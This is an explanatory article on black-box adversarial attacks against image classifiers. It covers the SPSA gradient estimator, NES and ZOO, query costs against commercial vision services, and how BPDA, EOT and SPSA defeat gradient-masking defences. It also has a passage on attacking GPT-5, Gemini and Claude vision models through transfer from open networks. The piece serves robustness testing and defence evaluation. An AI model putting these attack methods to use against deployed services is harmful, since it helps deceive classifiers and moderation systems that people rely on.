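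| Pairs averaged | CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) | 224 × 224 colour image (150,528 values) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 256 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 8,192 | 0.85 | 0.23 |

An estimate with a cosine of 0.23 is still useful, because a short step along it raises the loss by 23% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. On a locally linear loss, no estimate points downhill, because the dot product of a single-pair estimate with the true gradient is the square of the slope along *v*, which cannot be negative. At worst, the estimate from one pair is perpendicular to the gradient.

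If an attack uses only the sign of the estimate, as PGD does with the gradient, the effect of the noise depends on how the gradient is spread over the pixels. If every pixel's gradient has the same size, 8,192 pairs give about 95% correct signs for a CIFAR-10 image and about 59% for the larger image. When the sizes differ, the errors fall mostly on pixels with small gradients, where they weaken the attack least.

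The table also shows that, for a CIFAR-10 image, 8,192 pairs take 16,384 evaluations, while changing the values one at a time would take 6,144 and give the exact gradient of a locally linear loss. So for a single step on a small image, a large SPSA batch saves no evaluations over the older method. SPSA's advantage is that the attacker can stop much earlier and work with a poor estimate. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 94.5% accuracy, Uesato and colleagues found that SPSA cut accuracy below 5% after 2,048 evaluations per image, a third of the number needed for one exact gradient.

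Successive steps also average out some of the noise, because each one uses fresh random vectors. Spall based the case for SPSA on this averaging. In one simulation, a neural network with 412 weights controlled a wastewater plant, and Spall compared SPSA with changing the weights one at a time. After 80 steps the two methods had reached similar results, but SPSA had used 160 measurements and the other method 65,920. According to Spall's theory, with suitable settings, the whole search also needs fewer measurements by a factor equal to the number of variables, as the number of measurements grows very large.

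Coyle, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive directional gradients for parameterised quantum circuits*, are less optimistic. They train quantum circuits, for which no equivalent of backpropagation is known. They write that SPSA removes the dependence on dimension from each step, but that it comes back in the variance. For convex losses, which have no separate local optima, they prove a bound under which measuring fewer directions per step saves nothing overall, because the number of steps rises in proportion. Spall's theory concerns a different setting, in which the steps shrink over a very long run, so that many estimates come from nearly the same place. Spall also notes that SPSA compares best with other methods when the measurements are noisy, and most classifiers return exactly the same scores each time they are given the same image. An attack of a hundred steps is far shorter than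 the runs in Spall's theory, so it makes sense for an attacker to average many pairs within each step.

### From estimator to attack

Uesato and colleagues turned the estimator into an attack on classifiers. It tries to push the margin below zero:

1. Start at a random point in the ε-ball.
2. Draw *n* random vectors, evaluate the margin at both shifted images for each, and average the *n* estimates.
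3. Move the image in the direction that lowers the margin.
4. Clip every pixel to the ε-ball and to the valid range, then return to the second step.

The third step uses Adam, an update rule better known from training networks. For each pixel value, Adam keeps a running average of the estimated gradient and another of its square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second and moves the pixel by that ratio times the learning rate. On the first step the ratio is +1 or −1, so Adam moves every pixel by the full learning rate, just as PGD moves every pixel by α. After that the two rules differ. If the estimates for a pixel keep the same sign, Adam keeps moving it by close to the full learning rate. If the sign keeps flipping because noise dominates, the first average stays near zero and the pixel hardly moves, whereas a sign step like PGD's would move it the full distance each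 time.

The running average also carries information from one step to the next. With Adam's standard setting, each new estimate gets a weight of one tenth. Once the average has settled, it reduces the noise as much as averaging 19 separate estimates would. If the true gradient stayed the same, this would raise the cosine for a 224 × 224 image from 0.23 to about 0.71. The real gain is smaller because the gradient changes as the attack alters the image, and an attack that succeeds within a few steps never builds up a long average.

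Adam also cancels out any constant factor in the gradient estimates, because it divides one average by the size of the other. A bug in CleverHans, the open-source library of attacks where Uesato and colleagues released theirs, illustrates this. A later contributor noticed that the code multiplied every estimate by δ, which made it 100 times too small. In the bug report, *TensorFlow Implementation of SPSA seems to calculate gradient incorrectly*, the first plan was to fix the code and change the learning rate to match, but the contributor then realised that the error made no difference to the attack.

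These are the published settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Size of the shift, δ | 0.01 |
| Adam learning rate | 0.01 |
| Maximum number of steps | 100 |
| Batch size | 8,192 |

The attack stopped early once the margin fell below −5, in many cases after fewer than ten steps. Uesato and colleagues chose the settings to find adversarial examples reliably, not to save evaluations. Running all 100 steps on one image takes at least hundreds of thousands of evaluations.

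On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which the attack library Torchattacks uses for its version of SPSA, 0.01 is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness levels. At ε = 8, a pixel therefore needs a little over three full steps to get from its original value to the edge of its range. At ε = 2, the budget that Uesato and colleagues used on ImageNet, one full step is enough. The shifts of ±δ are then also larger than ε, so some of the images that the attacker evaluates lie outside the ε-ball. This is allowed because the attacker only reads the network's scores for those images, and the limit applies to the image that the attack returns.

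The batch size can mean either the number of vectors drawn or the number of images evaluated. The algorithm in the paper draws *n* vectors and evaluates two images for each, so a batch of 8,192 would mean 16,384 evaluations. But the documentation of CleverHans' *attacks module* defines the batch size as the number of evaluated inputs, so the same batch would contain 4,096 pairs. The cosines would then be about 0.76 for CIFAR-10 and 0.16 for the larger image. In Torchattacks, the number of samples means the number of pairs. Two papers that report the same batch size may therefore have run attacks whose number of evaluations differs by a factor of two.

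The default settings are a bigger danger. Torchattacks defaults to 128 pairs and a single step, and it starts from the original image instead of a random point. One Adam step moves each pixel by 0.01, about a third of the limit at ε = 8/255, using a gradient estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.2 on CIFAR-10. This is a very weak test of whether a network withstands SPSA, so a paper that reports an SPSA result needs to give at least the number of steps and the number of pairs.

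According to CleverHans's documentation, an attack without early stopping can find a misclassified image and then move back to one that the network classifies correctly. Setting the early-stopping threshold to zero prevents this, because the attack then returns the first misclassified image it finds. With the published threshold of −5, an attack that crosses zero but never reaches −5 continues until it runs out of steps, and could in principle end on a correctly classified image.

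### Why the size of δ matters

Backpropagation computes how the loss changes over an infinitely small distance, while SPSA measures how it changes over a distance of 2δ for each pixel. The two results agree on a smooth loss, apart from noise, but can be completely different on a loss with steps or fine ripples.

A loss that depends on one pixel might rise like a staircase, with steps 0.02 wide and 0.02 high, giving it an overall slope of 1. Each step is flat, so the derivative is zero everywhere except at the edges, where it doesn't exist. PGD would get a gradient of zero and stay where it was. SPSA with δ = 0.01 compares two points that are 0.02 apart. There is always exactly one edge between them, so the loss differs by 0.02 and the estimated slope is 1. A network that rounds its input before classifying it can produce such a loss.

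With δ = 0.001 the two points are 0.002 apart. At 90% of positions they lie on the same step, and the estimate is 0. At the rest they lie on either side of an edge, and the estimate is 0.02/0.002, or 10. The average over all positions is still 1, but an attacker at one position sees either 0 or 10. Drawing more random vectors at that position doesn't help when there is only one pixel, because +1 and −1 give the same estimate. A shift of 0.01 has the same problem if the steps are wider. With steps 0.1 wide and 0.1 high, the estimate is 0 at 80% of positions and 5 at the rest. So to measure the overall slope across the steps, the attacker needs a δ roughly as large as the steps.

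Ripples cause a different problem for PGD. Suppose the loss rises with a slope of 1 but also has a wave on top, 0.001 high and 0.001 long. The wave is too small to affect which images the network gets wrong, but its slope swings between about −6.3 and +6.3, so the computed gradient has the wrong sign at about 45% of positions. In a difference with δ = 0.01, the wave can change the estimate by at most 0.1, which is too little to reverse its sign. Uesato and colleagues suggested that on losses like this, SPSA might sometimes find better points than a search using computed gradients. They also cite a 2001 proof by Maryak and Chin that the randomness in SPSA lets it reach the global optimum under certain conditions, but note that these conditions do not hold exactly for attacks on networks.

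The bias from curvature grows with δ², so a larger δ isn't always better. But a very small δ is a problem if the scores vary from one evaluation to the next, as they do for a network that adds random noise. Dividing by 2δ magnifies that variation, and its contribution to the variance of the gradient estimate scales as 1/δ². Coyle and colleagues had this problem with quantum circuits, whose measurements are always noisy, and found that the choice of δ mattered more in practice than the number of directions.

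On an ordinary network, δ makes little difference. Hayes (2018), in *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples*, attacked 1,000 ImageNet-like images at ε = 0.05, aiming each time for the class the network considered least likely. SPSA succeeded on every image whether δ was 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001, though the median number of queries rose from 14,586 at the largest δ to 19,916 at the smallest. Each image has 268,203 values, so estimating a single gradient one coordinate at a time would have taken more than half a million queries.

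Hayes also tried a one-sided version that takes less computation, which compares a single shifted image with the current one instead of shifting both ways. Its success rate depended heavily on δ, rising from 9.88% at δ = 0.01 to 91.59% at 0.001 and 99.89% at 0.0001. The likely reason is curvature. If the loss curves upwards, both shifted images have a higher loss than a straight line would predict, and subtracting one from the other removes that error. A one-sided difference keeps the error, which shrinks only in proportion to δ. At the smallest δ, the one-sided attack also needed the fewest queries of any attack Hayes tested, with a median of 10,244. But that setting would be a poor choice against a staircase-shaped loss, and the two-sided version with a larger δ is better for a tester who suspects gradient masking.

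### Comparison with NES and ZOO

Besides SPSA, Uesato and colleagues tried two other gradient-free methods available in 2018, natural evolution strategies (NES) and zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO).

Ilyas and colleagues used NES in the score-based attack described earlier. NES closely resembles SPSA, but the entries of each random vector come from a normal distribution instead of being +1 or −1. They sampled the vectors in mirrored pairs, so their attack, like SPSA, compares images shifted in opposite directions. They then took ordinary PGD steps using the sign of the estimated gradient.

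The idea behind NES is different, however. It replaces the loss at the image with the average loss over a cloud of noisy copies, and looks for the gradient of that average:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x+\sigma u)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x+\sigma u)\,u\big]$$

Here *u* is the random vector, and σ, the spread of the noise, replaces δ. The right-hand side contains only losses, so the attacker can estimate it from outputs. The average is smooth even when the loss is not. On the staircase with steps of 0.02, a spread of 0.01 gives an average whose slope is within 1.5% of 1 everywhere. This also shows why a gradient-free attack can get past flat steps.

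Uesato and colleagues preferred +1 and −1 because Spall's theory requires them or a similar distribution. Spall's formula divides by the entries of *v*, and a normal distribution produces some entries so close to zero that the estimate becomes extremely large. NES avoids this problem by multiplying by the entries instead. The two methods are almost equally noisy. On a locally linear loss, the factor *D* − 1 in the squared error becomes *D* + 1 for normal entries, which is 3,073 instead of 3,071 for a CIFAR-10 image.

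ZOO estimates one pixel value at a time. In the version that Uesato and colleagues ran, it picks a batch of values, measures the slope for each and updates only those, again with Adam. They tested all three attacks on 100 ImageNet images at ε = 2, allowing up to 300 steps. The target was an undefended ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with 75% accuracy on clean images. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

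| Batch size | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

SPSA and NES never differ by more than one image. ZOO broke far fewer images, only about three at the smallest batch size, probably in part because it left much of each image unchanged. With 256 values per step, 300 steps can change at most 76,800 of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 image, and an ℓ∞ attack is strongest when every pixel changes. At a batch size of 8,192, ZOO can change each value about 16 times. The comparison is also a little unfair to ZOO, because Uesato and colleagues left out two refinements that its designers had used on ImageNet: choosing the most important pixels first and reducing the number of values to search. On CIFAR-10, where images are much smaller, all three attacks cut accuracy to 0% within 32,768 evaluations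 per image.

*Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* (2020) also says that ZOO has a high success rate but needs a huge number of queries because it estimates the gradient element by element. Ilyas and colleagues report that NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than such methods.

Uesato and colleagues concluded from these tests that the choice of gradient-free method was relatively unimportant, partly because SPSA and NES performed almost equally well. The choice also mattered little for their purpose, which was to show that certain defences had adversarial examples that earlier tests had missed. An adversarial example counts whichever method finds it, and if SPSA cuts a network's accuracy to 0%, a better optimiser can't reduce it further.

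That argument works when the attack succeeds but is much weaker when it fails. If ZOO with a batch size of 256 had been their only gradient-free attack on ImageNet, an undefended network would have appeared almost unaffected. The claim holds best for methods that change all pixels in random directions. Hayes found that three such methods, SPSA, NES and a version with uniformly distributed entries, needed about the same number of queries.

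*Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) compared three evolution strategies, which are search methods that generate random variations and favour the ones that work. All three fooled the networks easily in most cases, but in harder settings some had higher success rates and needed fewer queries than others. Gradient-free attacks developed after SPSA, such as Square Attack, do not estimate a gradient at all. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help.

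## What each attack needs and what it costs

PGD needs the network's weights to compute the gradient, while SPSA needs only the network's output scores. SPSA estimates the gradient from those scores, which takes far more evaluations of the network.

| | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Architecture and weights | Output scores |
| Work per step | One forward and one backward pass | 8,192 forward passes at the published settings |
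| Memory | Keeps each layer's output for the backward pass | Keeps no layer outputs |
| Larger images | Same number of passes per step | More pairs, in proportion to the number of pixel values |
| Settings to tune | Loss, step size, steps, starts | Loss, δ, learning rate, pairs, steps, stopping threshold |

PGD has to keep every layer's output in memory because the backward pass uses them all, from the last layer to the first. SPSA can discard each output as soon as the next layer has used it, but it needs memory for its shifted images. At four bytes per value, 8,192 of these images take up about 100 megabytes for CIFAR-10 and 4.9 gigabytes for colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker can use less memory by splitting the batch, and Torchattacks by default evaluates only 64 random vectors at a time.

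Each pass takes more computation on a larger image for both attacks, but only SPSA also needs more passes. The photograph has 49 times as many values as the CIFAR-10 image, so SPSA needs about 49 times as many pairs to estimate the gradient's direction equally well.

### The arithmetic for one image

Twenty steps of PGD take 20 forward and 20 backward passes. A backward pass that computes only the input gradient takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the attack requires roughly as much as 40 forward passes.

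SPSA at the published settings runs for up to 100 steps with a batch of 8,192. A full 100-step run requires 819,200 forward passes if the batch counts images, as in CleverHans, or 1,638,400 if it counts pairs, as in Torchattacks. The lower figure is about 20,000 times the computation of the PGD attack, and about 200 times that of a much heavier PGD test with 20 starts of 100 steps each.

On hardware that evaluates 10,000 images a second, attacking 1,000 test images would take about four seconds with 20-step PGD and nearly 23 hours with SPSA. Tuning widens the gap because each new setting requires another run. Carlini and colleagues warn that SPSA has many settings, which can be hard to tune.

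The SPSA figures are upper limits. Many of the attacks by Uesato and colleagues finished in fewer than ten steps, or fewer than about 82,000 evaluations. According to the CleverHans documentation, stopping early requires computing the loss at each step, which SPSA otherwise doesn't do, but this adds only one evaluation to the 8,192 in each step. Failed attacks use the whole budget, so robust networks take the most computation to test. If the attack fails on 500 of 1,000 images, those 500 alone take about 410 million evaluations.

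Most of this budget is for reliability. The undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell below 5% within 2,048 evaluations per image, 1/400 of the full budget. Uesato and colleagues compared batch sizes on ImageNet at a fixed total number of evaluations. With larger batches, the attack took longer to find its first adversarial examples but found them more reliably in the end.

Some defences also increase the computation needed for each evaluation. PixelDefend, published in 2017, adjusts every image with a generative model before classifying it, so each SPSA evaluation includes a small optimisation. Because of this extra computation, Uesato and colleagues tested it on only 100 images instead of their usual 1,000. They noted that the computation required could itself hide adversarial examples, because a longer attack might have found more.

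### Why adversarial training uses PGD

Adversarial training has to attack every training image repeatedly as the weights change, usually dozens of times or more. Attacking all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once with 7-step PGD takes 700,000 forward and backward passes, or 70 seconds on the hardware imagined above. SPSA would take 2.8 hours with 2,048 evaluations per image, and up to 47 days at the published settings.

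Uesato and colleagues concluded that adversarial training as then practised would not be viable for networks without usable gradients, because gradient-free attacks are orders of magnitude less efficient. Adversarially trained networks have therefore nearly always trained against PGD or a closely related attack. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a network with the attack used to train it is likely to overestimate its robustness, since the network may have learned to defeat that particular attack. Testers therefore have a reason to run SPSA even though it takes far more computation.

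### SPSA as a threat and as a diagnostic

An attacker who can see a network's output scores but not its weights can't compute the gradient directly, and so uses a method like SPSA. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) still describes such attacks as a serious threat and highly practical. Their results depend on the number of queries allowed. If an attack succeeds after 10,000 queries, anyone who can make that many can probably do the same. If it fails, the network has withstood only that method with that many queries, and more queries, a better search or a leaked copy of the weights might still break it.

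A tester who has the weights can run PGD and use SPSA to check for failures that PGD missed. Carlini and colleagues call this the most important reason to run gradient-free attacks. They expect PGD to do better on nearly every image as well as on average. Any image that SPSA breaks and PGD doesn't is a confirmed failure that PGD missed, and many such images are strong evidence of gradient masking. If SPSA breaks nothing new, the tester learns less, because SPSA may have been too weak.

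The two uses call for different settings. Ilyas and colleagues studied attacks by outsiders, and their NES attack used only 50 queries per step. For a 299 by 299 pixel image, that gives a gradient estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is only about 0.01. Small gains over many steps were still enough to fool an undefended network. With all the scores visible, the attack nearly always succeeded, with a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps.

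If an attack with the same settings failed on a defended network, the tester would not know whether the defence had worked or the gradient estimates had been too noisy. An outsider carrying out a real attack can often succeed with far fewer than SPSA's 819,200 evaluations.

Carlini and colleagues argue that the purpose of a test should determine its design. Someone protecting a spam filter from attackers who can't inspect the model needs a different evaluation from someone measuring the worst-case performance of a self-driving car's vision system.

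### Attacks on deployed services

The attacks outsiders can run depend on how the owner releases the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run PGD on it, as Fox and colleagues did with LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision. There is no fee per query, and only the attacker's hardware limits the speed. When a company serves a model through an interface, outsiders can only send queries or try a transfer attack. SPSA works only if the interface returns scores.

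In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues made Google Cloud Vision label a photograph of skiers as a dog, with 91% confidence. The attack started from a photograph of a dog and alternated between making the image more like the skiing photograph and raising its score for "dog". They reported no query count for this attack and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, twice the limit in their other tests.

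They did report median counts for their own ImageNet network: 11,550 queries with all the scores, 49,624 with only the top class and its score, and 2.7 million with only the top label. In the label-only case, they estimated the missing score by making 50 small random changes to the image and checking how often the network still returned the label they wanted. Each estimate took 50 queries, which explains nearly all of the 54-fold increase over the attack that could see the top score.

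Later attacks on the same service, Google Cloud Vision, needed much less. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) picked a random direction from a fixed set and added it to the image or subtracted it, depending on which helped. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) combined queries with transfer by computing its changes on 20 other networks and using the service's answers to adjust each network's weight. With a budget of 12 on the 0-to-255 scale, it changed the top label for 91% of 100 images, using an average of 2.9 queries per image.

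That is thousands of times fewer than the medians Ilyas and colleagues reported, but the task was much easier. Any new top label counted as a success, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had to produce one particular label. Google's labels also overlap. In the skiing example, the service returned both "dog" and "dog like mammal", so a change from one to the other would have counted.

### Query budgets and prices in 2025 and 2026

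Recent papers still differ widely on what counts as a small query budget. *GreedyPixel* (2025), which presents an attack that changes one pixel at a time, describes limits of 5,000 queries per CIFAR-10 image and 20,000 per ImageNet image as low. Against commercial vision services, the attack used at most 400 queries per image and considerably reduced confidence in the correct class, sometimes to zero. It changed at most 50 pixels but could change them by any amount, so the result is weak evidence about attacks within an ℓ∞ budget.

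*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses only the model's top label. It chooses a starting pattern based on the frequencies in the image, which takes no queries, and then flips the signs of whole regions of the pattern. The starting pattern is designed for attacks limited to few queries, such as fewer than 100. In tests that included commercial services and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the attack succeeded more often than earlier label-only attacks, particularly when few queries were allowed. An attack can work with so few queries because it doesn't need most of the gradient. Liu and colleagues cite earlier results in which getting the signs right for the 20 to 30% of pixel values with the largest gradients fooled networks more than 70% of the time.

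Query prices and rate limits also constrain attackers. Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2018 that Clarifai's image service charged 2.40 dollars per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. *From Head to Tail* (2025), a paper on reconstructing faces from a recognition system, puts commercial face recognition at 0.1 cents or more per call. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Azure Face allowed 20 calls a minute on its free tier and 10 a second by default on paid tiers. The same paper reports that Amazon allowed 25 to 100 calls a second for most image functions, depending on the region, and that Face++ started at about three a second.

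For some of the attacks above, the table assumes a price of 0.1 cents per call and a limit of 10 calls a second. The NES figures are medians for the ImageNet network.

| Attack on one image | Queries | Fee in dollars | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, top label only | 2.7 million | 2,700 | 3 days |
| SPSA, full run at the published settings | 819,200 | 819 | 23 hours |
| NES, top class and its score | 49,624 | 50 | 83 minutes |
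| NES, all scores | 11,550 | 12 | 19 minutes |
| GreedyPixel's limit for commercial services | 400 | 0.40 | 40 seconds |

The price of queries alone would stop few attackers who need to fool a service with only one image, especially if the service returns scores. Detection may limit them more. Fu and colleagues note that some services could check a user's past queries for signs of an attack, which would force the attacker to use fewer queries.

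The fee per call can also be a poor measure of a query's cost. If a moderation service flags an image as forbidden, it might suspend the sender's account, while if it accepts the image, the sender loses only the fee. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) adapts existing label-only attacks to such cases by balancing low-cost and high-cost queries, and cuts the total cost by up to 40% in some settings.

An attacker usually gets even less information from commercial models that describe images in words. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) attacked GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 using only their text output. An attack counted as a success if the model described content the attackers had chosen instead of what the picture showed. They covered parts of an image, asked the model about what was left, and used its answers to find which regions mattered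 most. They then computed the change to the image on a set of open networks, following those networks' gradients and clipping the change to the budget, much as PGD does.

The best success rate was 97%, with only a small number of queries to the target. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy built the attack by querying an open model instead of the target, the best rate was still 93%. Ilyas and colleagues cite a 2017 transfer attack on Clarifai in which only 18% of the images produced the intended label. The targets and definitions of success differ too much for a direct comparison, but an attacker in 2026 can attack a closed model effectively using gradients from open ones.

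## How a network can defeat PGD without being robust

PGD works only if the gradient points towards adversarial examples. Suppose someone rounds an undefended network's output scores to four decimal places. The network still misclassifies almost exactly the same images, but a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded scores unchanged, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD never moves from its starting point. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues use a similar example and point out that an attacker could still estimate the gradient by comparing outputs at separate points, as SPSA does.

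In gradient masking, a network still has adversarial examples, but the gradient no longer leads to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that mask gradients by design. They called this effect "obfuscated gradients" to distinguish it from masking that a network learns during training. They found three causes: steps without a usable derivative, randomness, and long chains of computation in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. For each, they found a way to repair the gradient so that an attack like PGD could work again. Uesato and colleagues also tested several of these defences in 2018, some of them with SPSA, so the two approaches can be compared.

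### Non-differentiable steps

JPEG compression represents each small block of an image as a mixture of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. This removes fine detail, which may include part of an attacker's change. In 2017, Guo, Rana and colleagues proposed compressing every image before classifying it, and suggested four other transformations that might have the same effect. They tested these defenses with transfer attacks, which were computed against the undefended classifier.

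Uesato and colleagues repeated this test for JPEG on ImageNet at ε = 2. The undefended classifier got every attacked image wrong, while the version with JPEG kept 15% accuracy. Ordinary PGD could not attack the defended version directly, because JPEG's rounding leaves no usable gradient. They therefore ran SPSA on the compression and the classifier together, and accuracy fell to 0%. They chose JPEG, one of the weaker transformations that Guo, Rana and colleagues had proposed, because it showed the problem clearly.

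Athalye and colleagues repaired the gradient instead. Their method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real defence on the forward pass but puts a smooth stand-in in its place on the backward pass. A compressed image looks much like the original, so the stand-in for JPEG can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. If *g* is the compression step, this gives

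$$\nabla_x\,\ell\big(m_\theta(g(x)),y\big)\;\approx\;\nabla_u\,\ell\big(m_\theta(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

In BPDA, the attacker compresses the image, computes the gradient at the compressed image, and uses it to change the uncompressed one. Suppose compression rounds a pixel to the nearest 0.1, the pixel is at 0.52, and the classifier's loss rises with a slope of 2. The classifier receives 0.5, even after a tiny change to the pixel, so the true gradient is zero. BPDA uses the slope of 2 and moves the pixel up. With steps of 0.02, the first step takes the pixel to 0.54, which still rounds to 0.5. The second takes it to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, and the loss rises by 0.2.

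Because this gradient is only approximate, BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks for 100 to 10,000 steps. Even 10,000 steps require about as much arithmetic as 20,000 forward passes of the classifier, roughly a fortieth of a full SPSA run. But unlike SPSA, BPDA works only if the attacker knows how the defence works and can find a good stand-in for it.

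Athalye and colleagues bypassed all five transformations with BPDA, gradient averaging (described below) or both, and cut accuracy to 0% with the strongest one. They limited the ℓ2 norm of their perturbations, as Guo, Rana and colleagues had, so their results are not directly comparable with the SPSA result.

A defence called thermometer encoding puts the non-differentiable step at the input. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers wrote a gradient attack for such inputs. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, which is about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, this attack left 50% accuracy on a normally trained network and 80% on one trained against the same attack. BPDA, which replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp, cut these figures to 0% and 30%. A network with ordinary adversarial training and no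 encoding kept 47% in the same study, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training against a weak attack.

### Vanishing gradients

PixelDefend changes each image's pixel values to make the image more probable according to its generative model. The version that Uesato and colleagues tested could change each value by up to 16 levels. PixelDefend's designers reasoned that most adversarial examples are improbable images, so making them more probable should undo the attacker's changes.

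To compute a gradient for the whole system, an attacker has to backpropagate through every step of the cleaning, and each step multiplies the gradient by another factor. If each factor is one half, 160 steps shrink the gradient to about 10<sup>−48</sup> of its original size, which rounds to zero in single precision. The PixelDefend paper describes an attack on the whole system as impractical for this reason. The strongest attack in its tests was FGSM, transferred from the undefended classifier.

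Uesato and colleagues built a version of PixelDefend for CIFAR-10 that kept 75% accuracy under this transfer attack at ε = 8. SPSA cut it to about 10%. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to cut accuracy to 9% at almost the same ε. The two results are so close partly by luck, because the teams implemented PixelDefend differently and the SPSA test used only 100 images, giving a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Still, two attacks that work in very different ways both broke the defence on about 90% of images.

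BPDA works only if the real defence stays in the forward pass. If the attacker used the identity function in both passes, the attack would leave out the cleaning step and become a transfer attack from the undefended classifier. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the defence with a stand-in on both passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend.

They also added PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network and found that it was no more robust than the same network without it.

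### Randomness

Some defences change the image at random before the network classifies it. Xie and colleagues proposed one that enlarges an image of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then places it at a random position in a black frame of 331 by 331. This gives about 12,500 combinations of size and position. The gradient is correct for the combination the network has just used, but the network will use a different one next time, and a change that fools it under one combination may fail under another.

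In their strongest test, Xie and colleagues attacked 21 fixed combinations at once. Uesato and colleagues reproduced this test on ImageNet at ε = 2, and the defence kept 36% accuracy. Xie and colleagues had ruled out attacking many more combinations as computationally impossible.

Such an attack doesn't need to try every combination. What the attacker wants to raise is the average loss over the network's random choices *t*, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

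$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[\ell(m_\theta(t(x)),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x\,\ell(m_\theta(t(x)),y)\big]$$

A random sample of combinations therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging more samples or taking many steps with fresh samples reduces the noise. Uesato and colleagues drew new combinations during the attack and reduced accuracy to about 1%. They did not use SPSA here, presumably because the network's own gradients worked well once averaged.

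Athalye and colleagues also used EOT on this defence and reduced its accuracy to 0%, from the 32.8% that Xie and colleagues had reported. They counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the same image ten times out of ten. They allowed larger perturbations, about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale instead of 2.

Another defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step and cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031. They also had to stop the gradients from exploding, which happened because the defence divided by numbers very close to zero.

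### Discontinuous activations

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) proposes an activation function intended to destroy the gradient. Each layer applies an activation function to its outputs before passing them to the next layer. The usual one, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. *k*-winners-take-all (*k*-WTA) keeps only the *k* largest values in the layer and sets the rest to zero.

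Suppose a layer produces 5.00, 3.01, 3.00 and 1.00, and *k* is 2. The next layer receives 5.00, 3.01, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 3.02, the next layer receives 5.00, 0, 3.02 and 0. Its output can jump sharply, which can change which values win in later layers. Xiao and colleagues proved that these jumps are so densely packed in a wide layer that even a small change to the input almost always crosses one. The network is linear between jumps, so PGD can still compute a gradient, but that gradient is valid only over a tiny distance.

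The network can still learn, because its output jumps much less often when its weights change than when the image changes. Xiao and colleagues doubted that BPDA could work here, because they knew of no smooth approximation of *k*-WTA and expected the errors from any approximation to build up from layer to layer.

They did check whether attacks without access to the network's gradients did better than attacks with it, which is a sign of gradient masking. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 51.4% accuracy under PGD and 73.4% under a transfer attack, which suggested that its gradients weren't masked. But transfer attacks were the only attacks without gradient access that they tried, and Tramèr and colleagues criticise this choice because transfer attacks are often weak.

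Croce and Hein attacked another of these networks, which had 79.28% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, at ε = 0.031:

| Test | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Reported by Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| APGD with a DLR loss aimed at specific wrong classes | 32.34% |
| Square Attack, up to 5,000 queries | 20.44% |
| Images that survived every attack in the suite | 18.50% |

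APGD found many adversarial examples that the original tests had missed, so those tests had been weak even as gradient attacks. The gradient-free Square Attack did much better than APGD. The full suite did slightly better than Square Attack alone, because the gradient attacks succeeded on some images where Square Attack failed. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

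Tramèr and colleagues tested two *k*-WTA networks that used a different design, ResNet-18. They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the margin as they moved a short distance away from an image. The margin stayed roughly level, jumped, and stayed level again, even though they changed the input by at most 0.1%. PGD's gradient measured the slope of one level stretch but gave no information about the jumps.

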